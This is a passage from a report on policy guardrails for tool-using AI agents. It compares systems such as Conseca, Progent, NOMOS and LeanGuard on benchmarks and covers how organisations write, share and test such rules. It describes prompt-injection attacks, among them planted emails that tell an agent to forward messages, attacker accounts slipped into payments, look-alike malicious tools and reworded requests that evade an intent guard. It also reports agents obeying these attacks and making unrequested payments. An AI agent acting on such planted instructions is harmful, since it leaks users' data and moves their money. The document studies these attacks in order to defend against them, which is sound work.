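Labels are only as reliable as the evidence for them, and the most obvious evidence, the tool's own description, is written by its supplier. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested how much it helps to have better evidence. The test used 16 tools, eight harmless and eight with hidden malicious behaviour, such as sending data to an outside server. Each malicious tool kept the description of the harmless tool it came from.

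One system turns evidence about a tool into facts, such as "has network access" or "reads environment variables", and applies general rules to those facts. For example, a rule could refuse any tool that both runs commands and uses the network.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Plus a log of requests to the operating system | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
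| Plus effects observed in a test environment | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With the description alone, the system did no better than chance, as expected when the descriptions match. Running the tools helped most. With source code, the system caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones because they had powerful features. One of these was an administrative tool that could run other programs and take screenshots.

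The 88% slightly overstates the system's performance. At that level, it admitted the harmless tools only with restrictions, and it admitted the two remaining malicious tools with restrictions or a warning. There were 16 tools, so each one changes the accuracy by about six percentage points. Ravindran and Deochake got the same 88% when they replaced the logical rules with a scoring program or a language model, so the evidence seems to have mattered more than the method of applying the rules.

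This suggests that the retailer should run a new tool with test data before labelling it. A test run covers only the inputs someone tried. An update can also change what the tool does, so a label should apply to the version that somebody reviewed.

### What the open libraries contain

If binding is the hard part, most ready-made guardrails should be ones that need little of it, and they are. A filter for toxic language takes a piece of text and works in almost any agent. A rule on refunds has to know which tool pays them. Four open-source collections show the difference:

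| Collection | Text filters | Checks on actions |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails (Nvidia) | Harmful content, jailbreaks, off-topic requests, personal data | "Execution rails" that check a tool's arguments and filter its results |
| Guardrails AI's hub | Personal data, toxic language, mentions of competitors | Mostly checks on the form or range of values in a model's output |
| OpenAI's guardrails | Harmful content, jailbreaks, off-topic requests, personal data | A model's check that tool calls match what the user asked for |
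| Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft) | Blocked text patterns | Lists of allowed and denied tools, and rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML |

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* offers filters that developers can switch on as they are, along with some for "agentic security". NVIDIA's *Overview of the NeMo Guardrails Library* describes execution rails, where tool calls can be checked. For complex logic, developers write their own checks in Python. The company deploying the agents therefore has to supply the rule and connect it to its agents, using the checkpoint NVIDIA provides.

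Microsoft's toolkit focuses on agents' actions. Microsoft (2026) launched it in April as seven packages that companies can install separately, with adapters for frameworks such as LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. It comes with starter packs of rules, including one for healthcare. Microsoft's *OWASP ASI Policy Mapping* matches each rule to risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The first three rules in the mapping guard against prompt injection and appear in every pack.

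Those rules can be shared in a pack because text patterns don't depend on a company's tools. For "tool misuse", Microsoft relies on lists of allowed and denied tools, which each company has to adapt to its own tool names. Microsoft rates the toolkit's coverage of that risk as "full". This can only mean that the toolkit has a component that addresses the risk, since a denied list that omits the refund tool won't block refunds.

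The toolkit judges each action separately, so if the rules allow an agent to read a database and post to Slack, it can post the customer list to a public channel. This is the retailer's main worry, and the toolkit's list of limitations includes it. The toolkit also doesn't enforce confidentiality labels on documents the agent retrieves. ACS lets rules use earlier calls and labels, but only if the host supplies them.

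### Reusable types with local contents

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach to reuse, in which a company can fill in five types of policy for IBM's open-source agent CUGA without rebuilding it.

- An intent guard blocks a request before the agent starts.
- A playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt.
- A tool guide adds advice to a tool's description.
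- A tool approval pauses the agent until a person agrees.
- An output formatter puts the answer into a fixed form.

Only intent guards and tool approvals can stop an action. Playbooks and tool guides change what the model reads, so they are still prompt instructions, although the model receives them when they are relevant.

Most of these policies apply when a request contains certain keywords or is close enough in meaning to a sample phrase. This avoids binding the policies to tools but makes them easier to evade. In the demonstration, an intent guard blocks the request "delete every contact in CRM" (the customer database). The researchers then simulate a reworded request that gets past the guard, but a tool approval finds the tool in the code the agent is about to run and stops the agent.

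On 26 business tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 46% with no policies to 72% with two and 78% with five. The policies specified which questions the agent couldn't answer, which of the benchmark's data sources returned errors, and how to avoid a particular counting mistake. Another company could reuse the five policy types but would have to rewrite nearly all of their contents.

### Reusing the written control

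Governments publish the most widely shared part of a guardrail, the written control. NIST has a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an "overlay" selects and adjusts controls from it for one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five AI use cases. Two of these concern agents, one for single agents and one for several agents working together.

The catalogue's control on information flow requires an organisation to control the movement of data according to "organization-defined information flow control policies". An overlay can explain why this matters for an agent that reads email and calls tools, but it can't supply the policies, because NIST doesn't know that the retailer's courier is allowed to see a tracking number but not the fraud notes. The control gives the retailer a duty and an auditor something to check, but the retailer still needs a predicate,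 a rule and a binding.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closer to a rule. The framework is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data that an agent can reach, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. With labels, the second piece of advice is easy to write:

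```
forbid any tool labelled IRREVERSIBLE
unless a person has approved this call
```

The retailer still has to decide which tools get the label. Nobody can unsend an email, so read literally, the rule would require a person to approve every delivery update. If the retailer exempts email, the rule no longer covers emailing a customer's address to a stranger, which is just as hard to undo. The retailer could label individual calls instead of the whole tool, and require approval only when an email goes to someone other than the customer, staff or an approved partner. It would then be using its own rule on recipients again, which relies on its own directory and partner list.

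## Is a shared library better than rules written for one agent or one task?

The retailer could give its support and purchasing agents the same rule on recipients, or write a separate rule for each. A shared rule is better for limits that should hold whatever an agent is doing, such as a ban on emailing card numbers. Rules that depend on an agent's job usually fit better when written for that agent, and a rule for a single task can be tighter still. The available experiments suggest this, but none compares a shared library with custom rules on the same set of agents.

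### Consistency against fit

The main argument for a shared library is consistency, since a policy then has the same effect everywhere. If each team writes its own rule, one agent may refuse to email the courier while another sends the courier the customer's whole record. A library also makes audits easier, because the privacy officer can read one rule and a list of bindings instead of every team's version. When the courier's contract ends, someone removes the courier in one place. New services are also less likely to go unprotected, which happened to the loan and brokerage services at Microsoft's demonstration bank.

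A shared library spreads mistaken rules as easily as correct ones. The airline's rule on basic economy wrongly blocked cabin upgrades, and in a shared library it would block them for every agent that used the rule. Correcting the rule once would also fix the problem for all of those agents.

The argument for writing rules for one agent or task is that agents have different jobs. The retailer's purchasing agent writes to suppliers all day, but its support agent has no reason to. A shared rule could let both agents write to suppliers, which gives the support agent more access than it needs, or it could include an exception for the purchasing agent. After twenty such exceptions, the shared rule would be hard to read and would lose much of its advantage for auditors.

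Even one agent may need different limits for different tasks. Databricks says in its description of its Omnigent software that the permitted purpose has to be set for each use case, because only the agent's owner knows which actions the task needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that a system needs more fine-grained policies as it meets a wider range of situations. For example, whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email says, whether the account is for work, and whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk. Rules written in advance can't cover every combination, so they block too much in some cases and allow too much in others.

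### Conseca: a policy for each request

People can't write a policy by hand for every request, so Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model write one. The model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts. Its policy lists, for each tool, whether the agent may call it, what the arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code checks every call against the policy and returns the reason for any refusal, so the agent can try something else. The model that writes the policy never sees the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant instructions.

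In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The policy allows `send_email` only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work.com address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids `delete_email` because the task doesn't involve deleting anything.

This policy fits the request much better than a general rule on email, but some of its details are arbitrary. It would reject a reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down". The conditions are also text patterns, which are easy to get wrong. Unless the pattern for recipients marks where the address must end, it also accepts an address at `work.com.example.net`. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for future versions. Developers can ask users to approve each policy before the task starts, but few people would keep reading such patterns carefully.

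The researchers tested a prototype on 20 invented office tasks, running each task five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or emails, because every task required such a change.

Conseca did better than the permissive policy when the researchers planted an email telling the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to employee@work.com. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails, and the permissive policy didn't prevent such actions. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The retailer's rule on outside recipients wouldn't have helped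 here, because the address belongs to the company.

But one of the two fixed policies blocked all changes and the other blocked almost none, so the test doesn't show whether Conseca is better than a careful set of rules for an email agent. Conseca also has trouble with requests such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", because the policy model can't read the email to determine which actions to allow.

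### Progent: a policy that tightens during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change while the agent works. A language model again writes the first version from the request and the list of tools. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple, and the agent has to look up the account number. The first policy can't name the account, so it allows transfers to anyone. Once a trusted lookup returns the number, the model can propose a new policy that allows transfers only to that account.

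To propose changes like this, the model has to read tool results, and an attacker may have planted text in them asking for a looser policy. Progent therefore gives each proposal to an SMT solver, the same kind of program that checks Cedar rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval, either from a person or through settings chosen in advance, if it would allow any call that the current policy refuses. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, whatever the model has read.

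Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the messages, files and web pages that an agent reads. It covers four agents, which handle banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| Policy written once for each request | 2.5% |
| Policy updated during the task, with every loosening approved automatically | 1.0% |
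| A person reviews the first policy and every loosening | 0% |

Even approving every loosening let fewer attacks succeed than never updating the policy, probably because only 6% of the updates loosened anything. The rest kept the policy as it was or tightened it. The 0% in the last row assumes a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject an attacker's address.

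People can also write Progent's policies by hand. *NOMOS* says an earlier version of the Progent paper reported that handwritten policies reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 0%. In that version, generated policies reduced attack success to 1.0% and lowered success on ordinary tasks from 79.4% to 76.3%.

On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time under generated policies and, again, 0% of the time under handwritten rules. Most of the successful attacks used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. A company could record that knowledge once, in a shared list, but a model given only the request and the tools' descriptions would not have it.

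### The unpaid bills

The team at Corners that built NOMOS compared its rules with Progent's generated policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The team wrote a one-page security policy for the banking agent, which its compiler turned into three rules. The main rule lets the agent send money only to recipients named by the user or already in the account's transaction history. These rules stay the same for every task, whereas Progent generates a new policy for each one.

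The researchers paired each of 16 ordinary tasks with each of nine attack goals and ran every pair twice, for 288 attacks. They also ran each task three times without an attack. "Benign success" in the table is the share of those attack-free runs that succeeded.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Benign success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
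| Progent's generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS's fixed rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent, all in tasks where the user's request didn't name the recipient's account. In nine, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month". In three, the user had asked it to pay the bill in `bill-december-2023.txt`, and the other four were about refunds. A policy based on such a request has no account number to check, so the attacker's account passed. The fixed rule relies on the transaction history instead of the request's wording, and in the same tasks it refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker.

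In the task with the bill file, the fixed rule blocks the legitimate payment along with the attacker's, because the real payee's account number also appears only in the file. The bill therefore remains unpaid. An earlier version of the bank's policy let the user approve a payment to an account number found in a document. The researchers removed this option because each AgentDojo task consists of a single instruction, with no user to ask for confirmation. A real bank could keep the confirmation step, and the bill would probably get paid.

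NOMOS's lead of 8.3 points in benign success could easily be due to chance, since with only 16 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.2 to +25.0. Its lead of 15.3 points in tasks completed under attack is statistically significant, with an interval from 3.8 to 29.2.

The set-up may also have favoured NOMOS. Its developers ran the test, and they had revised their banking policy after seeing which ordinary tasks it blocked. Progent was tested without handwritten policies because its public code doesn't include any. Gemma 4 26B, a small model, both ran the agent and wrote Progent's policies, whereas Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o for both.

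Neither system was a shared library in this test, since NOMOS's rules were written for one banking agent. But the result suggests that a fixed rule can be better than a generated one when the organisation has information missing from the request, in this case the list of known payees.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on customer-service tasks in *LEANGUARD* and found no improvement. Progent lowered task success from 72.7% to 66.9%. The agent carried out a forbidden call in 2.6% of conversations with Progent and 2.0% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These tasks involve no attacker, so they don't test Progent's main purpose. But they illustrate a limit of any policy derived from a customer's request, which shows what the customer wants but not what the company allows.

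### The same rule for four agents

The rest of the *NOMOS* experiments come closest to testing a shared rule. *NOMOS* uses a separate page of policy for each of AgentDojo's four agents, but all four sets include a similar rule, which checks whether the user named the person, channel, web address or file the agent is about to act on. The rule's effect on ordinary work varied enormously.

| Agent | Attack success rate, without and with rules | Benign success, without and with rules |
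|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The travel and banking losses are small enough to be chance, but the other two are not. Users of a banking agent usually name the payee, or the payee is in the history. Users of a messaging agent often ask for things like "summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team". The agent has to find the article's address by reading Bob's message, which is also how it would find an attacker's address. A rule that allows only targets the user named would block both addresses.

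A change to one predicate shows the trade-off most clearly. In an earlier set of Slack rules, the predicate read only an argument called `recipient`, which most of the Slack tools don't have, so the rule often did nothing. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 attempts, and benign success was 57.1%. The compiler then gave the tools without that argument a broader predicate, which reads any argument that names a target. This stopped all the attacks but cut benign success to 14.3%. The two sets of Slack rules differ only in this repair, so the predicate almost certainly caused the change.

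A rule written for one agent or task might do better here. For example, it could let the agent post to any existing channel in the company's workspace but still require the user to name any outside address. The researchers leave open whether this exception would allow the attacks to succeed again.

### LeanGuard's domain policies and its template

Sankar and colleagues tested both approaches with one system, LeanGuard. Its policies are written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. The researchers proved that the code that allows or refuses a call does exactly what the policy's formal definition requires, but they did not prove that the policy itself is sensible.

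In tests on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, the retail, airline and telecom agents each had their own policy, with rules drafted by a language model and corrected by people. Averaged over five models, task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when each refusal came with an explanation, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Without explanations, it fell to 68.9%, which was a significant drop. Even with explanations, success fell by 7.9 points in retail while rising slightly for the other two agents, so writing rules for one domain doesn't guarantee that they fit it.

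The three policies came to 583 lines of code, of which 62 were definitions that all three shared. About nine-tenths of the code was specific to individual agents, although the agents did similar work. All three policies ran on the same engine.

For DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the researchers instead used one template for 199 tools in seven domains. One of its eight rules requires an exact grant for everything a call would do, such as reading a particular record or placing a trade. Another requires a fresh confirmation for sensitive changes. People still had to review a description of each tool, which is the binding work described in the previous section.

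With the template, the success rate on benign tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the harmful instruction comes from the user, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%.

| Domain | Benign success, without and with template | Direct attack success, without and with template |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
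| Computer files | 22.2% → 3.0% | Not tested |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |

The researchers gave the DTap agents permission to read data but not to change anything, so the results don't show that domain policies work and shared templates fail. A travel agent that can't make a booking will fail at booking whichever policy it has, just as Tsai and Bagdasarian's agent completed nothing when a fixed policy blocked all changes.

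The reasons for the failures confirm this. With the template, the agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks that they had completed without it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard first intervened by blocking a patient's registration, and in another 810 by blocking some other change that nobody had authorised. These two groups make up 94% of the failures. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, the completion rate for ordinary tasks did not fall.

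Some failures seem to come from the template's poor fit. In 67 cases, LeanGuard first refused a call because it couldn't determine what the call would do. Sixty of these were in finance, where the reviewed description of the trading tool required a price and many orders had none. More such cases might have appeared if the agents had been allowed to make changes, because a task that fails at its first step never reaches the later steps.

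The attack figures have the same problem. An agent that can't change anything is hard to misuse, so attacks would probably succeed more often once the agents had the permissions they need. LeanGuard's results are evidence that carefully written domain policies can work without reducing performance much, but they are almost no help in judging how well the template would work with suitable grants.

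### General and specialised judges

Companies face a similar choice with judge models. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared single classifiers that cover 15 kinds of unsafe content with a system that sends each conversation to one or more of five specialists. On conversations from the same sources as the training data, the specialists scored 72.2 out of 100 for naming the right kinds of violation, and the best single classifier scored 71.8. On two sources not used in training, the specialists scored 53.0 and the best single classifier scored 46.4.

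The specialists' advantage was smaller when the task was just to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones, so a company that only wants to block unsafe text might reasonably use one general judge. Developers can also add a specialist for a new threat without retraining the others. Most of the test material was conversation, so the results may not apply to judges of tool calls.

### When does sharing pay?

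A simple calculation can show how these considerations trade off. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a shared rule takes 40 hours to write, test and agree on, and a bespoke rule takes 12 hours for each agent. Each agent that uses the shared rule needs two hours of binding, and staff lose another four hours dealing with calls that the shared rule wrongly blocks and a bespoke rule would not. For n agents, the costs in hours are:

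shared = 40 + (2 + 4)n

bespoke = 12n

With six agents, a shared library takes 76 hours and rules written for each agent take 72. With seven, the shared library takes 82 hours and the separate rules take 84, so sharing saves time from the seventh agent onward. This result depends heavily on the time lost to wrongly blocked calls.

| Hours lost per agent | Sharing costs less from |
|---|---|
| 0 | The 5th agent |
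| 4 | The 7th agent |
| 6 | The 11th agent |
| 8 | The 21st agent |
| 10 or more | Never |

In the last row, binding and lost time together take at least as many hours as writing a custom rule, so adding agents never makes up for the initial 40 hours. The messaging agent would probably belong in that row, since the shared rule blocked most of its ordinary work.

Sharing becomes more worthwhile when the policy changes. If the policy changes once and each edit takes three hours, the shared rule needs one edit, while the bespoke rules need one per agent. With four lost hours per agent, sharing then saves time from the fifth agent instead of the seventh. A good public library would help even more. If the company could adopt an existing rule after five hours of checking, sharing would take 11 hours for the first agent, compared with 12 for a bespoke rule.

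For the retailer's two agents, sharing rules would take 52 hours of work and writing bespoke ones 24. The retailer might still choose to share, because this calculation leaves out the harm from a breach. A team that writes its own rule may forget a case that the shared rule covers, and one leaked customer list could cost the retailer far more money than 28 extra hours of work. The calculation also doesn't apply to policies like Conseca's, which a model writes in moments. Their main drawbacks are the time people spend reviewing them and the damage done by mistakes in policies that nobody reviews.

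### Three layers

A company doesn't have to choose one approach for all its rules. It can have a shared minimum for every agent, domain rules for each kind of agent, and task rules that may only narrow what the other two allow. In pseudo-code, the retailer's rules on email might be:

```
# Shared minimum, kept by the security team
forbid any tool labelled SENDS_MESSAGE
when   the message contains a card number

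# Domain rule, kept by the support team
permit send_email
when   every address in call.to
       is in staff_directory
       or is session.customer_email
       or is in approved_partners

# Task rule, for one chat about a late parcel
forbid send_email
unless every address in call.to
       is session.customer_email
       or is courier_address
```

The task rule is a forbid rule, so in a language like Cedar it can't give the agent new permissions. A model could write such rules for each conversation, and at worst they would block too much or fail to tighten the limits. If the model also wrote permit rules, the company would need a check like Progent's to make sure the new policy was no looser than the old one.

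The banking test suggests that shared rules and task rules could each stop attacks the other misses. A fixed rule about known payees would have stopped the 16 attacks that got past Progent's policies. But in 8 of the 288 attacks on the agent with NOMOS's rules, the attack led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark doesn't count these as successful attacks, since the attacker's account received nothing. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and in one task the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments when the user had only asked a question. A task rule for answering a question would not have needed to allow payments. Nobody ran the two kinds of rule together on these tasks, so the benefit of combining them is plausible but unmeasured, and we don't know how many calls they would wrongly block.

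How a system combines its layers also matters. Progent checks the fixed policy first, and its decision is final if one of its rules matches the call, so a task policy can't undo a fixed ban or narrow a fixed permission. If the retailer's fixed policy permitted `get_customer`, for example, no task policy could restrict which fields the agent read. A task policy can, however, allow calls that the fixed policy doesn't mention. A shared minimum for Progent should therefore consist mostly of bans and leave permissions to the lower layers.

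The shared minimum should also be short. If task and domain rules can only add restrictions, an agent that legitimately needs an exception can get one only by asking the owner of the shared rule. A sensible test for each proposed rule is whether any agent's ordinary work would break it. The messaging agent's work would break the rule that users must name every target, so that rule belongs with the banking agent's domain rules. The ban on emailing card numbers probably passes the test.

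Task rules can also be too narrow, because an agent may discover halfway through that it needs another tool. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack for the company's website finds a link that someone posted to a blog. Reading the blog would be useful, but the original policy doesn't allow it. Someone then has to approve a looser task rule, which should still stay within the shared and domain rules. If only 6% of updates need approval, as in Progent's test, people may have time to consider each one.

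The retailer probably doesn't need a model to write its task rules. The customer's menu choice already limits which fields the support agent can read, and it could also select the permitted recipients from a short list the support team has reviewed.

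## How does an organisation check that its rules still match its policy?

Different people maintain each of the retailer's three layers of rules, and all three layers will need changes as couriers, tools and laws change. Software can't directly compare a rule with a policy sentence, because the sentence is prose, but the retailer can compare the rule's decisions with the ones the policy's owner wants. Every method of comparison misses some mistakes, so it makes sense to use several before a rule takes effect and repeat them when something changes.

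### The sentence, the rule and three people

The retailer's rule on large refunds might have this entry in a register:

```
rule       REFUND-07, version 1
sentence   "Refunds over €200 need a manager's approval."
source     Returns policy, section 4, March 2026 edition
reading    Refunds on the same order count together
owner      Head of customer service
engineer   Support tools team
reviewer   Internal audit
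review by  1 March 2027
```

Traceability means recording which policy sentence each rule enforces. When the system in *NOMOS* blocks a call, it gives the agent the rule's name and the policy sentence behind it. The register should also list every policy sentence, with either its rule or the reason it has none, because reading the rules alone doesn't reveal which parts of the policy they leave out. In *NOMOS*, for example, the compiler took rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections.

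A rule can cite the right policy sentence and still enforce only part of it. In the *NOMOS* travel tests, the policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The rule citing this requirement checked only whether the user had asked for some change. In one test, the user had asked the agent to send an email, so the rule let the agent create a hotel event that an attacker had planted.

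The policy's owner knows what the policy sentence should achieve but may not be able to read the rule. The engineer knows what the rule does and which tools exist. The reviewer, who wrote neither the sentence nor the rule, looks for tool calls on which the other two would disagree. All three should approve the entry, including the line explaining how to interpret the policy sentence.

Many disagreements with the rules are about what the policy means. In *NOMOS*, a language model gave a second opinion on 159 calls that handwritten rules had already judged, and it disagreed with the rules on 77 of them. The model had a fact wrong in 30 of these cases, and the rules were at fault in three. Another 43 depended on how to read the policy, mostly on whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes, and one case remained unresolved. Only the policy's owner can settle questions like those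 43. The sample was chosen to include many violations, so disagreements are probably rarer in everyday use.

### Test cases

The owner and engineer can start by agreeing on a list of calls and the right decision for each:

| Proposed refund | Approval on record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €200.00 | None | Allow |
| €200.01 | None | Refuse |
| €350 | For this order | Allow |
| €350 | For a different order | Refuse |
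| €150, after €150 on the same order | None | Refuse |

The owner should fill in the last column, because an engineer who has misread the policy would probably write tests with the same mistake. The last row settles a question that the sentence left open. The engineer then runs all the tests in the list after every change to the rule.

Test cases cover only situations that somebody thought of. They can also go out of date without failing. If a developer renames the refund tool, tests that use the old name will still pass, even though the rule no longer applies to any real refund. Building the test calls from the tool's current schema would prevent this.

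### Replaying recorded runs

Recorded runs contain situations that nobody thought to test. *NOMOS* describes software that applies new rules to recordings of an agent that ran without them. For each combination of rule and tool, the software counts the calls that the rule would have refused in runs where the agent completed its task. A useful rule should refuse few calls in these runs, and the software flags any combination where the rule would have refused at least 90% of them.

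This is how the developers caught the telecom rule described earlier. The rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, so it refused 47 of the 49 requests. About half of successful runs contained such a request, so enforcing the rule would have disrupted much of the agent's legitimate work.

The same condition applied to the tool for restoring a customer's phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The developers could therefore remove the condition from one tool and keep it on the other. They also added the faulty rule to the tests they run on new versions of the compiler.

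A less extreme fault can stay below the 90% threshold. The airline's rule on basic economy wrongly blocks upgrades, but the replay refused only 31 of 43 calls to the tool involved, so it flagged nothing. Lowering the threshold to 70% would have flagged that tool, but also rules that were working properly. Many of the refusals came from the requirement for a fresh confirmation before each change, which the recorded agent often ignored.

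A successful run can contain a call that broke the policy, so not every refusal in a replay is a mistake. A replay also can't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, because the recording continues as if the refusal had never happened. Counting refusals finds only rules that block too much. To find rules that block too little, the retailer would have to replay runs with known violations and see which ones the rules allow.

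### A trial that blocks nothing

A log-only trial applies a new rule to current traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to do this for one rule while the others stay in force. The service counts how often the trial rule matches a call and how often it would have changed the decision. AWS calls such a change a "decision flip". If an existing rule already refuses a call, a trial rule that forbids it will match but won't cause a flip.

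AWS treats a sustained count of zero flips as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But a rule attached to the wrong tool would also produce zero flips. If the retailer knows that its agent sometimes pays large refunds without approval, and REFUND-07 shows zero flips, it should look for a second refund tool that the rule doesn't cover.

The count can also mislead when two rules are on trial together, because the service compares each trial rule with the active rules but not with other trial rules. Suppose the retailer adds a voucher tool and tests a permit for all vouchers alongside a ban on vouchers over €50. No active rule permits vouchers yet, so the engine already refuses them all. The ban therefore causes no flips and looks useless, while the permit appears to allow vouchers of any size. Once both rules are active, the ban will block vouchers over €50.

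AWS recommends using days or weeks of real traffic to choose a classifier's threshold. A refund rule probably needs a trial that includes the busy weeks after Christmas. But every violation during the trial goes through, so the retailer might prefer to immediately enforce a rule against disclosing customer data and accept some wrongly blocked calls.

### An edit that looks stricter

Later changes to a rule need checking too. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, except for limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. If q is the quantity and L means that the order is for a limited edition, the rule changes as follows:

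before: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

after: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

The extra condition narrows the exception and so widens the permission, even though it looks like an added restriction. The new rule allows discounts that the old rule blocked on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units, such as an order for 73.

Cedar's solver can detect this by comparing the two versions for every possible request. It reports that the rules on refunds are "equivalent" and the rules on discounts are "more permissive". The retailer could require the owner's approval for any change that the solver reports as more permissive.

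The comparison covers far more cases than a list of tests, but it compares the new rule with the old one, not with the policy. If the old rule doesn't match the policy, an equivalent new rule won't match it either. Cedar's proofs also don't cover conditions on earlier calls, so the retailer couldn't use the comparison if it wrote REFUND-07 as a temporal rule.

### Two sound rules that block each other

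Some faults appear only when rules are combined. Suppose one of the retailer's rules lets the agent open a case only after the customer has verified their identity with an emailed code. Another lets the agent send a code only if there is an open case to attach it to. Each rule is reasonable, but together they prevent the agent from doing either.

The structural checks in *NOMOS* examine one rule at a time. When the researchers wrote a pair of rules with this fault, the system loaded both without reporting an error. Replay could also miss the fault. If half of the recorded agents opened the case first and half sent the code first, each rule would block about half of the calls, well below the 90% threshold.

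A simple calculation would find the fault. It starts with the set of tools that the agent can use immediately, then keeps adding any tool whose conditions the tools in the set can satisfy, until there are none left to add. The agent can never use the tools left out, which here would include `open_case` and `send_code`.

### When the surroundings change

A rule can also stop working even if nobody edits it. If a developer renames the refund tool and the permit rule uses the old name, default deny blocks every refund, and staff will soon notice. If the permit rule applies to all tools with a certain label and only the forbid rule uses the old name, refunds continue without the €200 limit. *NOMOS* reports a similar mismatch in one set of rules for the office agent, where five of the six links between rules and tools depended on an argument that the tool didn't have. Attacks succeeded about as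 often with those rules (7.7%) as without any (7.3%).

Changes in the law are harder to detect automatically, because they don't change any tool or rule. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when many duties for high-risk systems begin under the EU AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, then amended the Act and moved the date for many of those systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. It also added a ban, effective in December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A company that heard only about the delay could miss the new ban. The register therefore records the edition of each source and a review date, and somebody has to follow the law between reviews.

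Correcting a rule can cause problems. On AWS, changing a temporal rule ends the open sessions, and the next request in each one fails. Managers may then have to repeat approvals, and a bank that changed a rule at noon could give every customer a second daily allowance. It would be safer to make such changes at night, or to keep the limit in the payment system as well.

### Exceptions that expire

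Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty coffee machine and wants to refund up to €400 without a manager's approval until the end of January. A separate permit wouldn't work in Cedar, where a forbid always overrides it, so the exception has to go into the forbid rule. In pseudo-code, where `total` includes the proposed refund:

```
# REFUND-07, version 2, with exception EX-12
# Requested by: recall team
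# Approved by: head of customer service
forbid issue_refund
when   total_refunded_on_order > 200
unless a manager has approved this refund
       or ( order.product is in recall_list
            and total_refunded_on_order <= 400
            and now < 1 February 2027 )
```

Because the date is in the rule, the exception ends even if everybody forgets about it. With a calendar reminder, the exception would stay open until somebody acted. The date also makes this rule stricter, because it narrows the exception. Adding a condition to the exception in the discount rule made that rule looser, because it was a permit.

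If the recall team keeps asking for extensions, the owner should probably change the policy. Once everybody expects an exception to be renewed, it is no longer temporary, and the written policy no longer describes what the retailer does.

### What to measure

Three measures seem especially useful for deciding when to revise a rule.

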